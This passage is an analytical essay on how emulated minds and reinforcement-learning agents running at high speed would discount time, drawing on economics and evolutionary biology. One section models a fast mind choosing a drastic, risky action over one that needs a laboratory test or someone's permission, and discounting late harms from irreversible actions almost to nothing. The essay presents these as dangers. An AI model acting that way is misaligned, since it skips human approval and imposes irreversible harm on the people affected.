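An em that is paused during a delay doesn't experience the wait, like someone in cryonic storage. If it discounts strictly by experienced time, the delay doesn't make a later reward worth less to it. The em that earlier took £100 on 1 July over £150 on 31 July would choose the £150 if it were paused between those dates.

Slowing down also reduces how much an em discounts a wait. If its speed varies during the wait, the k in its discount rate kδ is its average speed. An em that runs at k = 1,000 for 86 seconds a day and is paused the rest of the time lives through about one subjective day per calendar day, so it discounts next month about as much as a human with the same δ would. It can still think very fast when it needs to.

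Several replies to Cannell's post about minds running a million times faster than ours pointed out that such minds could pause or slow down. One reader said that someone bored by watching a bullet cross the room could sleep for a few milliseconds. For such a mind, the bullet would take three or four subjective hours to cross a room five metres wide. Another reader saw no reason why an uploaded person would always want to run at top speed. This seems to me the best answer to the idea that fast minds would be too impatient for space travel, since a crew that can pause doesn't have to endure the voyage.

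The economist Tyler Cowen saw a similar possibility in Krugman's spaceships. In *The theory of interstellar trade*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he imagines leaving a penny in a savings account, flying off at nearly the speed of light, and returning a billionaire who has hardly aged. At 5% interest, this would take about 520 years on the planet. Travellers could in effect lower their time preference by spending on fuel, so Cowen suggests that interest rates couldn't rise above the cost of skipping ahead in this way. Pausing an em should be far cheaper than flying it, since a stopped program needs only storage.

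Cowen then asks what would happen if everyone did it. Reinganum (1986) argues in *Is time travel impossible?* that free time travel would force interest rates to zero. A traveller could deposit $100 in 1985, collect $194.87 in 1992 at 10% interest, then go back and repeat this without limit. But a sleeper can't return to 1985 to spend the money or deposit it again. Cheap pausing would still tend to lower interest rates, because more people would be content to save. It probably wouldn't lower them to zero, since interest comes from projects that somebody has to stay awake to run. As more minds went to sleep, wages for the rest would rise, and some sleepers would wake up to work.

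### What a pause costs

Pausing removes pure time preference and the wear of thinking from the discount rate, but a paused mind still faces hazards that accumulate in clock time. With the figures used earlier (δ = 0.01, μ = 0.001 and λ = 0.02), an em at k = 1,000 has a half-life of value of 23 days while awake and about 35 years while paused. The paused half-life could be shorter, because a paused em can't notice a failing disk or object when an operator wants its storage space.

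A paused mind also needs its caretakers to care about someone who will wake in the distant future. In *The economics of relativity* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Cowen asks whether we should deny astronauts the fuel for a safe landing because they will return, barely older, millions of years from now. He finds this absurd, but a caretaker who discounted by the calendar would have a reason to deny them the fuel.

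A paused em earns interest but no wages. The em choosing between £100 and £150 gains £50 by pausing but gives up 82 subjective years of work, so pausing is financially worthwhile only if it would have saved less than about 61p in each of those years. Pausing therefore suits minds that live on investments better than minds with jobs. The em also loses those 82 years of life if its hardware will fail on a fixed date, but only postpones them if the hardware wears out with use.

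A rich sleeper faces the opposite problem of deciding when to wake up. After a century at 5% interest, its fortune is 131 times as large. Because it discounts by experienced time, it doesn't discount for the century it slept through, so another century of sleep looks just as attractive. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call a version of this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". An em can escape the paradox because extra money matters less to it as its fortune grows. Eventually, another 5% isn't worth a further 2% risk of never waking.

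Sandberg and colleagues apply the idea to whole civilisations, suggesting that we see no aliens because they are asleep until the universe gets colder. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature, so by their estimate the same energy could power up to 10³⁰ times as much computing if used a little over a trillion years from now. A civilisation that could pause itself would experience the wait as an instant. They add that it would have to face little risk while it slept, give up nothing important by sleeping, and be able to stop its more impatient members from using the saved energy early.

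Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is nothing to gain by sleeping yet. Instead of sending the heat from computing into the sky, a civilisation can move the disorder into other matter that is not yet at a uniform temperature, and it can do this as efficiently now as later. Waiting would become worthwhile only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used it up. Before that, it has a reason to expand, partly because anything it doesn't control may waste the resources it hopes to use.

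Rivals make a long pause dangerous on a smaller scale too. While one em sleeps for 30 days, a competitor at k = 1,000 gets 82 years of work done, and may have taken the sleeper's customers and made its skills obsolete. The sleeper could leave a copy running at human speed to wake it in an emergency, which would cost roughly a thousandth as much as running the em at full speed. But the copy would need a second or two to read an alarm, and the competitor experiences over half an hour in two seconds.

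## What time preference competition would favour

Fast minds that sleep too long or spend their wealth too quickly may leave fewer copies of themselves than their rivals. If copies keep their original's attitude to delay, some discount rates will spread and others will die out, whether or not philosophers consider them rational. Biologists and economists have already asked which discount rates natural selection would have favoured in people.

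### A child counts for half

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, looked for the discount rate at which no gene for more or less patience could gain ground. Take a mother who can eat some food now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the return at the age her mother is today. The daughter will then have as many child-bearing years ahead of her as the mother has now, so the food would do as much for her future children as it would have done for the mother's. But she carries only half of her mother's genes, so selection favours the investment only if it at least doubles the food. If a generation lasts T years and the population grows at rate g, the discount rate is

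(ln 2)/T + g

The formula includes population growth because one birth is a smaller share of a larger population. In Taiwan in 1906, a generation lasted 28.9 years. With that generation length and almost no population growth, which Rogers assumes was normal before the last few centuries, the formula gives a discount rate of 2.4% a year. Rogers thought this rate agreed reasonably well with long-term interest rates.

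The agreement is probably a coincidence. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment*, point out that mothers have children at different ages. The same reasoning gives 3.5% for a mother of 20 with a newborn daughter and 2.3% for a mother of 30, and a single interest rate cannot match both.

The factor of one half may not make parents impatient. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, compared a sexual species with an asexual one in which parents divide their resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Sex halves the value of helping a child in any year, so the halving cancels out when a parent compares this year with next. But sex also leads parents to keep more resources for themselves, so they survive longer and can end up more patient than asexual parents.

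### Growth, death and shared disasters

The part of the theory that doesn't depend on sex is better supported. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) starts with individuals whose risks of death are independent. Selection then favours discounting at the population's growth rate plus its death rate, because someone who delays having a child may die first, and everyone else's descendants multiply during the delay.

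For humans, this sum looks too small to explain measured discount rates. Robson and Samuelson cite hunter-gatherer death rates of 1% a year at age ten and 4% at sixty, with almost no long-run population growth. Some studies, however, put people's discount rates at 12% to 20%. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) write in *Why wait?* that mortality alone predicts rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals.

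Robson and Samuelson's main result is that risks shared by the whole population widen the gap between the favoured rate and that sum. Suppose each member of a population makes one copy of itself a year, and about once a decade a disaster kills all but one in 1,024. Each disaster cancels ten doublings, so the population doesn't grow in the long run. Adding zero growth to the average death rate of about 10.5% a year gives a sum of 10.5%. But a member that puts off all its copying for a year ends up with half as many descendants as one that doesn't. Disasters don't change that ratio, because they shrink both families in the same proportion. Competition therefore favours discounting by half each year, a continuous rate of 69%.

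Human history may have followed a milder version of this saw-tooth pattern. Present-day hunter-gatherer populations often grow by more than 2% a year, which they could not have done for long without crashes. But 2% growth plus 1% to 4% mortality is well short of 12%. The argument also assumes that crashes kill patient and impatient people at the same rate. If people who have stored food are more likely to survive a famine, selection favours saving.

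Extinction is the extreme case of a shared risk. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out how heavily an individual, a family and a line of genes should each discount for death. Births can wholly or partly offset individual deaths but not extinction, so all three should discount fully for the risk of extinction. They conclude that the more strongly people believe in this risk, the less they will want to invest in preventing it.

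That may be sound advice for a mind that cares about its descendants, but competition wouldn't produce minds that follow it. Collins notes in *Impatience and aggregate risk* that if a disaster kills everyone, their time preferences make no difference. We can observe only the populations that escaped, and in them, families that ignored the risk of extinction have outgrown families that took their benefits early because of it.

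### Minds that share everything

A new copy of an em shares all of the original's values, so Rogers's factor of one half disappears. In Growiec and Prettner's formula for a line of genes, α measures how much of the line a birth passes on, and it is below 1 in a sexual species. If a population of constant size loses 2% of its members a year, α = 0.5 gives a discount of about 1% a year for those deaths. Growiec and Prettner don't discuss copied minds, but a perfect copy would have α = 1. The discount for individual deaths would then be zero, because the heir would want the benefit for the same purposes as the original did.

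Competition would favour discounting for population growth and for any loss that an heir cannot make up. In the single-sex model of *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, passing resources between generations brings the discount rate to the rate of population growth. If an em's savings vanish when it dies, its risk of death must be added to that rate.

Growth mostly follows wall-clock time. Copying an em's file may take seconds, but each copy needs a computer to run on, and factories take time to build computers. Suppose the number of ems doubles every month, about as often as the economy does in Hanson's scenario. Competition then favours a discount rate of 8.3 per wall-clock year for ems of every speed, so the value of a benefit halves with each month of delay.

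An em that discounted by subjective time would lose out to more patient rivals. Suppose ems at k = 1,000 can either make one copy today, which will make a second within 30 days, or put the same money into a project that yields three copies in 30 days. An em that discounts at 3% per subjective year values the three later copies at about a quarter of one copy today, so it makes one now. After 30 days it has two copies and a patient rival has three. If both families keep reinvesting everything in this way, the patient one is 130 times as large after twelve rounds, or about a year. Borrowing against the slow project wouldn't save the impatient family, because it would spend the loan early and still have less left for copies.

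The same rule determines how long to train an em before copying it. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an animal should put off breeding for as long as waiting raises its fertility faster than the population grows and the young die. If the number of ems doubles monthly and the risk of losing an em in training is negligible, an extra subjective year of training at k = 1,000 takes under nine hours and need only make the em 0.8% more productive to be worthwhile. At human speed, it would have to make the em 4,096 times as productive.

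Fast minds might also speed up production. In Hanson's scenario, economic growth becomes about 180 times faster and thought 1,000 times faster. If the favoured discount rate follows economic growth, it rises from 4.6% to about 830% per wall-clock year, but falls from 4.6% to 0.83% per subjective year. Competition would then make ems less patient than people in clock time but more patient in experienced time. It would keep the rate at 4.6% per subjective year only if production sped up as much as thought.

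Experienced time also matters because copies' goals diverge as they live. A copy that has spent 500 subjective years in a different job may no longer want what its original wanted, in which case α for that pair is below 1. A family of ems could limit this by leaving its savings to a recently saved copy.

### Whether long views win

Hanson expects competition to favour patience eventually. *Long Views Are Coming* treats history as a contest between organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future, which they have so far pursued almost entirely through short-term behaviour. Predators plan parts of a chase, and farmers reliably saved grain for the winter and seed for the spring only after a great deal of cultural selection. Organisations today make modest plans a few years ahead. Hanson argues that if the contest goes on long enough, units that care about the distant future and can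 plan for it will come to dominate. This requires no treaty, since each firm, family or nation gains by learning to plan further ahead than its rivals.

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson connects this with kinship. He argues that children get half of our attention because they share half of our genes, and he predicts that our descendants will take much longer views. He also used Rogers's argument in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, where a commenter objected that ageing explains most discounting. The commenter argued that a mother gives to her child instead of her future self because she will be old by then, and that this would also be true of an asexual species.

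The objection is largely right, and it fits Rogers's equations. When the investor collects the return in person, Rogers finds no discount for delay itself, only for the investor's declining ability to have children. The factor of one half applies only because age makes the daughter a better recipient than the mother's later self. Neither explanation applies much to ems. If an em's mind wears out after some hundreds of subjective years, the em can leave its savings to a younger copy with the same values.

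Growth is a more serious problem for Hanson. While the population of minds doubles every month, selection favours those that halve the value of a benefit for each month of delay, which is a short-term outlook in clock time. Such growth cannot last, because a billion ems that doubled their numbers monthly would outnumber the atoms in the Earth within twelve years. Once growth slows, the favoured discount rate falls towards the rate of losses that an heir cannot make good, and Hanson's prediction becomes much more plausible. It still requires minds that can plan far ahead, since caring about benefits beyond one's planning horizon brings no advantage.

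### Who inherits the stars

The dispute over Cannell's post on minds that run a million times faster than ours is a good test of this reasoning. For such minds, light travels 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of an airliner, and a signal to the nearest star takes more than four million subjective years. Cannell thought each gain in speed would strengthen the economic case against starships, so accelerated civilisations would turn inward.

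Several readers replied that it doesn't matter what most civilisations do, because if a single one expands, it and its descendants will end up with nearly all the resources. One reader added that, unless one power controls everything, an argument that most minds would stay at home has to be extraordinarily strong to matter. If a million independent societies each have a one in 100,000 chance of ever sending out a ship, the chance that at least one does so is 99.995%. Cannell's own forecast makes this more likely, because in it fast civilisations split into a great many cultures as messages between them come to seem impossibly slow.

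This depends heavily on the chances being independent. A million copies of one em may all make the same decision for the same reasons, in which case the overall chance is only one in 100,000. Copying removes Rogers's factor of one half, but it also removes much of the variety that the replies to Cannell rely on.

Another reader pointed out that only so much data fits into a given space, so a civilisation that turns inward and never fetches matter from elsewhere will reach its limits much sooner. Even minds with no interest in the stars as places might therefore want them as raw material.

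Expansion through space would favour patience. A civilisation spreading at a constant speed in all directions for t years occupies a volume proportional to t³, which grows at a rate of 3/t. If its population grows in proportion to the volume, it grows by 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a millennium and 0.03% after ten thousand years. The discount rate that competition favours would fall with this growth rate. These are wall-clock years, because thinking faster doesn't make starships travel faster.

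So the reply to Cannell is a strong argument about who will own most of the matter in the distant future, but weaker evidence about how those owners will discount. They might have no pure time preference, they might discount steeply by experienced time and sleep through the voyage, or they might just like exploring.

It is even less informative about the first fast minds. Suppose patient ems start as one in a million and their number relative to the rest grows by half every 30 days, as in the copying example. They would need nearly three calendar years to equal the rest in number, which is longer than Hanson's guess for the length of the whole em era. The first emulations would have the preferences of the people whose brains were scanned, and those preferences evolved in bodies that aged and reproduced sexually. Learning agents built from scratch have no such ancestry. Their designers set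 the discount factor, mostly for computational convenience, according to Tannira and Bettencourt.

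## When a fast mind would rush and when it would think longer

Whether a mind acts hastily depends on what it gains by waiting as well as on its discount rate, whatever sets that rate. In Tannira and Bettencourt's analysis, an agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it, and act when the two rates are equal. Because only the gap between the rates matters, an agent whose rewards have stopped growing looks the same from outside as one that has become impatient.

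Speed can change how fast a reward grows as well as the discount rate. At k = 1,000, a plan that improves because the mind is thinking about it improves a thousand times as fast by the clock, but a reward that grows because bacteria are multiplying in a dish grows no faster than before.

### How much of a task is waiting

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists the speed of the outside world among the factors that would limit a very intelligent AI. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. A project such as curing a cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that greater intelligence cannot reduce.

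Today's AI agents vary widely in how they split their time between thinking and waiting. In the tasks that *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) covers, the language model's processing took 71% to 98% of the running time, and tools such as web searches took most of the rest. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), an automated research agent spent 90% of its time running experiments.

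If the models became a hundred times faster and nothing else changed, a task that was 98% thinking would finish 34 times faster, one that was 71% thinking 3.4 times faster, and the research agent only 1.1 times faster. Even in the first task, waiting would grow from 2% of the running time to two thirds.

Some of this waiting isn't strictly physical. The research agent's experiments are computer programs, and faster hardware might shorten them too. But a mind that speeds up alone still has to wait for everyone else's machines. On the web-browsing tasks in *SPORK* (2026), half of the tool calls took about 1.2 seconds or less, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. At k = 1,000, the mind would experience 1.2 seconds as 20 minutes and 70 seconds as about 19 hours.

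### Thinking before acting

Take a mind that can act only once, and whose chance of success depends on how long it thinks first. After s subjective years of thought, let the chance be

1 − e^(−s/τ)

where τ (tau) measures how hard the problem is. Thinking for τ years gives a 63% chance of success, and each further τ years removes 63% of the remaining chance of failure. Let r be the part of the discount rate that follows the clock (such as the risk of shutdown), per wall-clock year, and let ρ (rho) now be the part that follows experience (such as mental wear), per subjective year.

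The chance of success grows at a rate of

(1/τ)/(e^(s/τ) − 1)

per subjective year. A mind that discounts only by the clock loses r/k per subjective year, because each year of thought takes 1/k of a calendar year. Setting the two equal gives the best amount of thought:

s* = τ ln(1 + k/(rτ))

A mind that discounts only by experience loses ρ per subjective year however fast it runs, so k drops out:

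s* = τ ln(1 + 1/(ρτ))

The next table applies this to a problem with τ = one month, for minds that discount at 3% a year on one clock or the other. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.)

| | Subjective thought | Wall-clock time | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, either clock | 6 months | 6 months | 1 in 400 |
| k = 1,000, discounting by the clock | 12.9 months | 9.4 hours | 1 in 400,000 |
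| k = 1,000, discounting by experience | 6 months | 4.4 hours | 1 in 400 |

A fast mind that discounts by experienced time does exactly as much thinking as it would at human speed, so it isn't careless, though someone who saw it settle a six-month problem in a few hours might call it rash. If it discounts by clock time instead, it thinks longer, because the extra thinking takes only five hours and reduces the value of success by less than 0.002%. Each tenfold increase in speed then adds about 2.3 subjective months of thought.

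If a mind discounts partly by experienced time and partly by clock time, its total rate per subjective year is ρ + r/k, which falls as its speedup k rises. In this model, speeding up a mind never makes it think less before acting. A fixed delay after the decision doesn't change this. If the benefit of success comes only when a ship arrives a month after the mind acts, the delay reduces the value of that benefit by the same proportion however long the mind has thought.

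### Waiting for the world

Now suppose the mind has finished thinking and can act in one of two ways. A drastic option works 60% of the time and gives its result after one day. A careful option works 95% of the time but takes 30 days, because it includes a laboratory test or needs someone's permission. If either option fails, the mind gains nothing.

A mind that discounts at 3% per wall-clock year takes the careful option at any speed. The extra 29 days cost it about a quarter of one percent of the reward, and it would choose the drastic option only if its rate were above 579% a year. For a mind that discounts at 3% per subjective year, the values change with speed:

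| Speed-up (k) | Drastic option | Careful option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 193 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

Above k = 193 or so, this mind takes the drastic option. The general condition for switching is

k > ln(p₂/p₁)/(ρ(t₂ − t₁))

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success of the drastic and careful options, and t₁ and t₂ are their delays in wall-clock years. Without pure time preference, a mind with only the mental wear assumed earlier, 0.1% per subjective year, switches at a k of about 5,800.

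So discounting by experience causes haste about experiments, permissions and feedback, but not about thought. At k = 1,000, the same mind would not wait 30 days for a test, but it would think for up to 18 subjective years, or 6.6 days by the clock, if that gave it a plan as reliable as the careful option. An impatient fast mind might therefore work very hard to replace tests with theory or simulation. This would sometimes work. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some slow experiments, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what now requires live animals. The mind would take the bigger risk when thought can't replace the test.

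Haste about experiments also means learning less. Tannira and Bettencourt use a standard problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option that always pays F and an unknown one that pays either 1 or nothing. If the unknown option has a chance ψ (psi) of being good, and one trial shows whether it is, the agent should try it whenever

F < ψ/(1 − γ + γψ)

where γ is the weight of a payoff one round later. Suppose each round is a 30-day crop and a new variety has a 30% chance of being good. At human speed and 3% a year, a farmer should try it unless the old variety already yields 99.4% of what the new one might. An em at k = 1,000 that discounts by experience should stick with the old variety if it yields even 32%. If the em could test the crop in a simulation as fast as itself, each round would take 30 subjective days, and it would be as willing to experiment as the human.

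### What else the mind could be doing

A mind that doesn't discount at all can still have a reason to hurry, because waiting may keep it from other work. Biologists have studied this in animals that feed from one patch after another. The best-known result is Charnov's marginal value theorem, on which a forager should leave a patch when the rate at which it is finding food there drops to its average rate across the whole habitat. In the form given in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, the best time t to spend in each patch satisfies

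F′(t) = F(t)/(T + t)

where F(t) is the food gathered in that time and T is the journey to the next patch. The longer the journey, the longer the forager should stay. According to *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, humans, monkeys, seals and even plants behave in roughly this way.

We can treat problems as patches and thinking as foraging. Suppose a mind works on a series of problems with τ = one month, and each new problem takes one calendar day to arrive. At human speed, it should give up on each problem after about 7.5 days, by which time it has a 22% chance of having solved it. At k = 1,000, the gap between problems lasts 2.7 subjective years, so it should give up only after 3.6 subjective months and will solve 97% of them. The fast mind is more thorough because the opportunity cost of thinking longer is low when it has only one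 problem at a time and little else to do.

The effect reverses when the patch's yield falls in clock time and the other work is mental. For patches whose yield decays exponentially, *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* says the forager should stay for ln(r₀/R)/g, where r₀ is the starting yield, R the average rate elsewhere and g the rate of decay. Suppose an em is advising a building crew, and its advice is initially worth 100 times what a human could earn elsewhere, but the value halves every day. If the em runs at human speed, it should stay for 6.6 days. If its other work pays ten times as much because it thinks ten times as fast, it should leave after 3.3 days. If it thinks 100 or more times as fast as a human, it shouldn't take the job.

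Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, applied similar reasoning to how quickly an animal acts. Their simulated rat chooses an action, such as pressing a lever, and how long to take over it. Acting fast costs effort, C/ℓ for an action that takes time ℓ, while acting slowly costs Rℓ in lost rewards, where R is the average reward per unit of time. In the simplest case, the total is smallest when

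ℓ = √(C/R)

This explains why hungry rats do everything faster, including grooming. Food is worth more to them, so every second away from it costs more.

If an em at k = 1,000 earns a thousand times as much per clock second, the formula implies that it should act about 32 times as fast, since √1,000 is 31.6. If its robot arm took one second to pick up a cup when the em ran at human speed, the arm should now take about 0.03 seconds, which the em experiences as about 32 seconds. The movement feels slower to the em because faster thought doesn't reduce C, the physical cost of moving the arm quickly. For a purely mental action whose cost depends on how many subjective seconds it takes, the best clock time would be a thousand times shorter, and the action would feel as long as before.

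Some evidence suggests that people also speed up when rewards are higher. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which participants responded faster when the task was paying more on average. Niv and colleagues also suggested that the brain represents the average reward by its background level of dopamine. That idea is less well supported, and *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) reports a contrary result. However, a fast mind's reason to hurry doesn't depend on dopamine.

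### How opportunity cost can look like discounting

Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2013), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, derived a discount curve from lost rewards alone. In their theory, called TIMERR, an animal remembers its average reward rate A over a recent window of length W. It then picks whichever option gives the highest rate over that window and the coming delay together. A benefit B at delay t is worth the same to it as an immediate reward of

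(B − At)/(1 + t/W)

The numerator subtracts what the animal would normally have earned during the wait. The denominator spreads the benefit over a longer period and, on its own, gives the ordinary hyperbola.

With a window of 100 days, £1,000 due in 30 days is worth (1,000 − 300)/1.3, or £538, to a person who would otherwise earn £10 a day. An em at k = 1,000 that could earn £10,000 a day should refuse to wait for it, since its other work would bring in £1,000 in 2.4 hours. Namboodiri and colleagues developed the theory to explain the choices of animals and people in experiments, so applying it to ems is an extrapolation, but the reasoning about lost earnings is simple enough to carry over.

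Losing the chance to start again is a cost too. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, call this the "apportionment cost" of time. Suppose a mind has one kind of project, earns nothing between projects, and cannot begin the next until the present one ends. If it spends time t_out between projects and t_in on each one, a project that pays B is worth only

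B/(1 + t_in/t_out)

as an immediate reward. This is again a hyperbola, produced by a mind that only wants to earn as much as possible per unit of time.

Speed makes this curve much steeper if the time between projects is spent thinking. Someone who thinks for 30 days and then waits 30 days for an experiment should accept half the payoff to skip the wait. At k = 1,000, the thinking takes 43 minutes, and a mind that sits idle during experiments should accept a thousandth of the payoff, because it could use the 30 days for another thousand rounds of thinking. Discounting by clock time does not prevent this haste.

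### Working through the wait

Most of the opportunity cost disappears if the mind can do other things while it waits. Niv and colleagues assume that their rat can do nothing else until it finishes an action, which they call a "critical simplification." Namboodiri and colleagues allow for rewards earned during the delay. If the animal can still earn a fraction f of its usual income while it waits, the opportunity cost falls from At to (1 − f)At. They note that people facing an abstract choice between $100 now and $150 in a month hardly expect the $150 to be their only income that month.

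An em that can keep earning its full £10,000 a day has f = 1, so the £1,000 due in 30 days is worth £1,000/1.3, or £769, if its memory window is still 100 calendar days. If the window is instead 100 subjective days, it lasts 2.4 hours by the clock and the £1,000 is worth about £3. Whether the em discounts by clock time or experienced time therefore depends on which one sets its memory window. Namboodiri and colleagues argue that the window should suit how fast the surroundings change, since an animal shouldn't use its winter experience to judge foraging in summer. For an em whose income depends on slow physical processes, that favours a window set by the calendar.

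Combining the earlier examples shows how much parallel work matters. Suppose a mind does a series of projects, each needing six subjective months of thought followed by either the drastic or the careful option. The table shows how many projects succeed per calendar year.

| | Drastic option | Careful option |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, idle while waiting | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| k = 1,000, idle while waiting | 185 | 11.5 |
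| k = 1, working while waiting | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| k = 1,000, working while waiting | 1,200 | 1,900 |

If the mind sits idle while it waits, the drastic option becomes the better choice at less than four times human speed, even with no discounting at all. If it works on other projects, the careful option wins at every speed. (Pausing would spare it the experience of waiting, but it would still lose the work.)

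A mind working in parallel at k = 1,000 would have about 164 careful tests running at once. If there is only one laboratory, it becomes the bottleneck, and the drastic option might then be the better use of lab time, even for a perfectly patient mind. The mind would also get each result back after 82 subjective years of work on other things, so it would need good notes.

Some work can't be split up in this way. According to *SPORK*, an agent could make only 15% to 25% of its tool calls at the same time as the previous call on two common sets of tasks. That limits parallel work within one task, but the agent could still switch to another. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent enough for researchers to pursue at the same time. A fast mind would therefore lose little by waiting if it had plenty of unrelated projects, but a great deal if it had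 only a single long chain of experiments.

### When failure is final

The careful option is better because the mind gets only one attempt. If the mind could repeat the drastic option every day until it worked, it would have a 99% chance of success within five days. Trying quickly and often would then be sensible rather than hasty, whether the mind discounted by experienced time or by clock time.

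Suppose instead that failure does lasting damage that is as bad as success is good. Before discounting, the drastic option is then worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and the careful one is worth 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. A mind that discounts at 3% per subjective year switches to the drastic option at a k of about 630 instead of 193. If the damage is at least one and a half times as bad as success is good, the mind never switches, because doing nothing is at least as good as the drastic option.

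But this restraint works only if the mind suffers the damage soon. If the harm arrives a calendar year later, a mind at k = 1,000 that discounts by experienced time at the same rate gives it a weight of about 10⁻¹³, so the harm has almost no effect on its choice. A mind that discounts by clock time gives the harm 97% of its full weight. Discounting by experienced time is therefore most dangerous when an irreversible action brings an early benefit and a late harm.

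### When more thought stops helping

The thinking model assumes that enough thought can solve any problem, which is often false. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists lack the data to choose between their theories and might not do much better if they were superintelligent. Suppose thought alone can never raise the chance of success above 70%. This cap doesn't change the best amount of thought, but at k = 1,000 a mind that discounts by clock time uses its extra seven subjective months to raise the chance from 69.8% to 70%. A 30-day test that raised it to 95% would be worth far more, so willingness to wait would matter much more than willingness to keep thinking.

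Returns to thought can also diminish more slowly than in the model. If the chance of failure after s years is 1/(1 + s/τ), the first few months help almost as much as before, but later thought keeps helping for much longer. With τ = one month and a rate of 3%, a mind at human speed should think for about 20 months. At k = 1,000, it should think for 20 subjective months if it discounts by experience, but for 53 subjective years, or 19 calendar days, if it discounts by the clock. For a mind that discounts by the clock, speed can therefore double the amount of thought or multiply it by thirty, depending on the problem.

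### Deadlines and rivals

A deadline set by the calendar leaves a fast mind plenty of time to think. If a decision is due tomorrow, a person facing the problem with τ = one month has only a 3% chance of solving it in time. A mind at k = 1,000 has 2.7 subjective years, more than twice as long as it would want to spend on it. But a deadline in 20 days rules out the careful option for every mind, however fast or patient.

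Rivals create less predictable deadlines. Namboodiri and colleagues suggest that larger rewards attract more competitors and so disappear faster. In a simple version of their formula, a prize of B shrinks to

B/(1 + cBt)

after a delay t, where c measures how strong the competition is. If rivals would take half of a £1,000 prize in one day, about £32 is left after 30 days. A £10,000 prize leaves only £33, so a bigger prize gives hardly any more reason to wait.

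The rivals' speed also matters. Suppose they get, on average, one chance per subjective year to take the whole prize first. If they run at human speed, a mind at k = 1,000 can almost ignore them. If they also run at k = 1,000, it should cut its thinking from 12.9 subjective months to 2.6, even if it discounts only by clock time. Its chance of failure then rises from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 13.

The same rivals make it even harder to wait for events in the outside world. If they speed up along with the mind, a mind with no time preference should choose the drastic option over the careful one at about six times human speed. This assumes that the rivals can win by thinking alone. If they also have to wait 30 days for a test, thinking faster won't help them win sooner, and the mind has time to run the test too.

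## Discount factors in reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Unlike an emulation, it discounts future rewards at a rate its designer chooses. The designer sets a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, and the training algorithm multiplies the value of a reward n steps away by γ^n. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for about half its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. As a rule of thumb, the agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps in this case.

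An agent with discount factor γ discounts a reward by the number of steps before it arrives, where a step is one round of observing and acting. A step may last a millisecond or a week, and the agent may think a little or a lot during it. The number of steps therefore matches clock time only if every step lasts equally long, and experienced time only if every step contains the same amount of thought.

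### Ten seconds or a hundredth of a second

Suppose a robot acts 10 times a second with γ = 0.99. Its designer then raises the rate to 10,000 times a second.

| Steps per second | γ | Horizon in steps | Horizon in clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 100 | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.99999 | about 100,000 | 10 seconds |

To keep the old horizon, the designer has to replace γ with γ^(1/1000), or about 0.99999. More generally, *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) gives the discount rate per unit of clock time as

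r = −ln γ / Δt

where Δt is the length of a step. For the original robot this is about 0.1 per second, or roughly 3 million per year. A robot that acted 10 times a second and discounted at 3% a year would need a γ of about 0.9999999999.

Some engineers already adjust the discount factor, γ, to the rate at which an agent makes decisions. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) describes walking machines that learned at between 3 and 20 decisions a second. Its formula sets γ at 0.833 for the slowest and 0.975 for the fastest, which gives all of them a two-second horizon. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) also fixes the horizon in physical time, but notes that with shorter steps, many more actions are candidates for the credit when a reward arrives.

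### Faster hardware and finer steps

Running a trained agent on faster hardware is different from training it with shorter steps. Training usually produces a policy, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. If the agent runs in a simulation that speeds up with it, it will wait as many steps for a larger reward as before, like the emulation in the virtual house.

In the outside world, the designer can choose how often the agent acts. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the time a network takes to process an observation limits how many actions it can produce per second. Faster chips raise that limit, but the agent can still act 10 times a second and sit idle or think for longer between actions, which keeps its horizon at 10 seconds. If it acts 10,000 times a second instead, a reward that was 50 steps away is now 50,000 steps away, and the agent sees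 long runs of almost identical observations that it never met in training. We then can't predict its behavior from its old γ.

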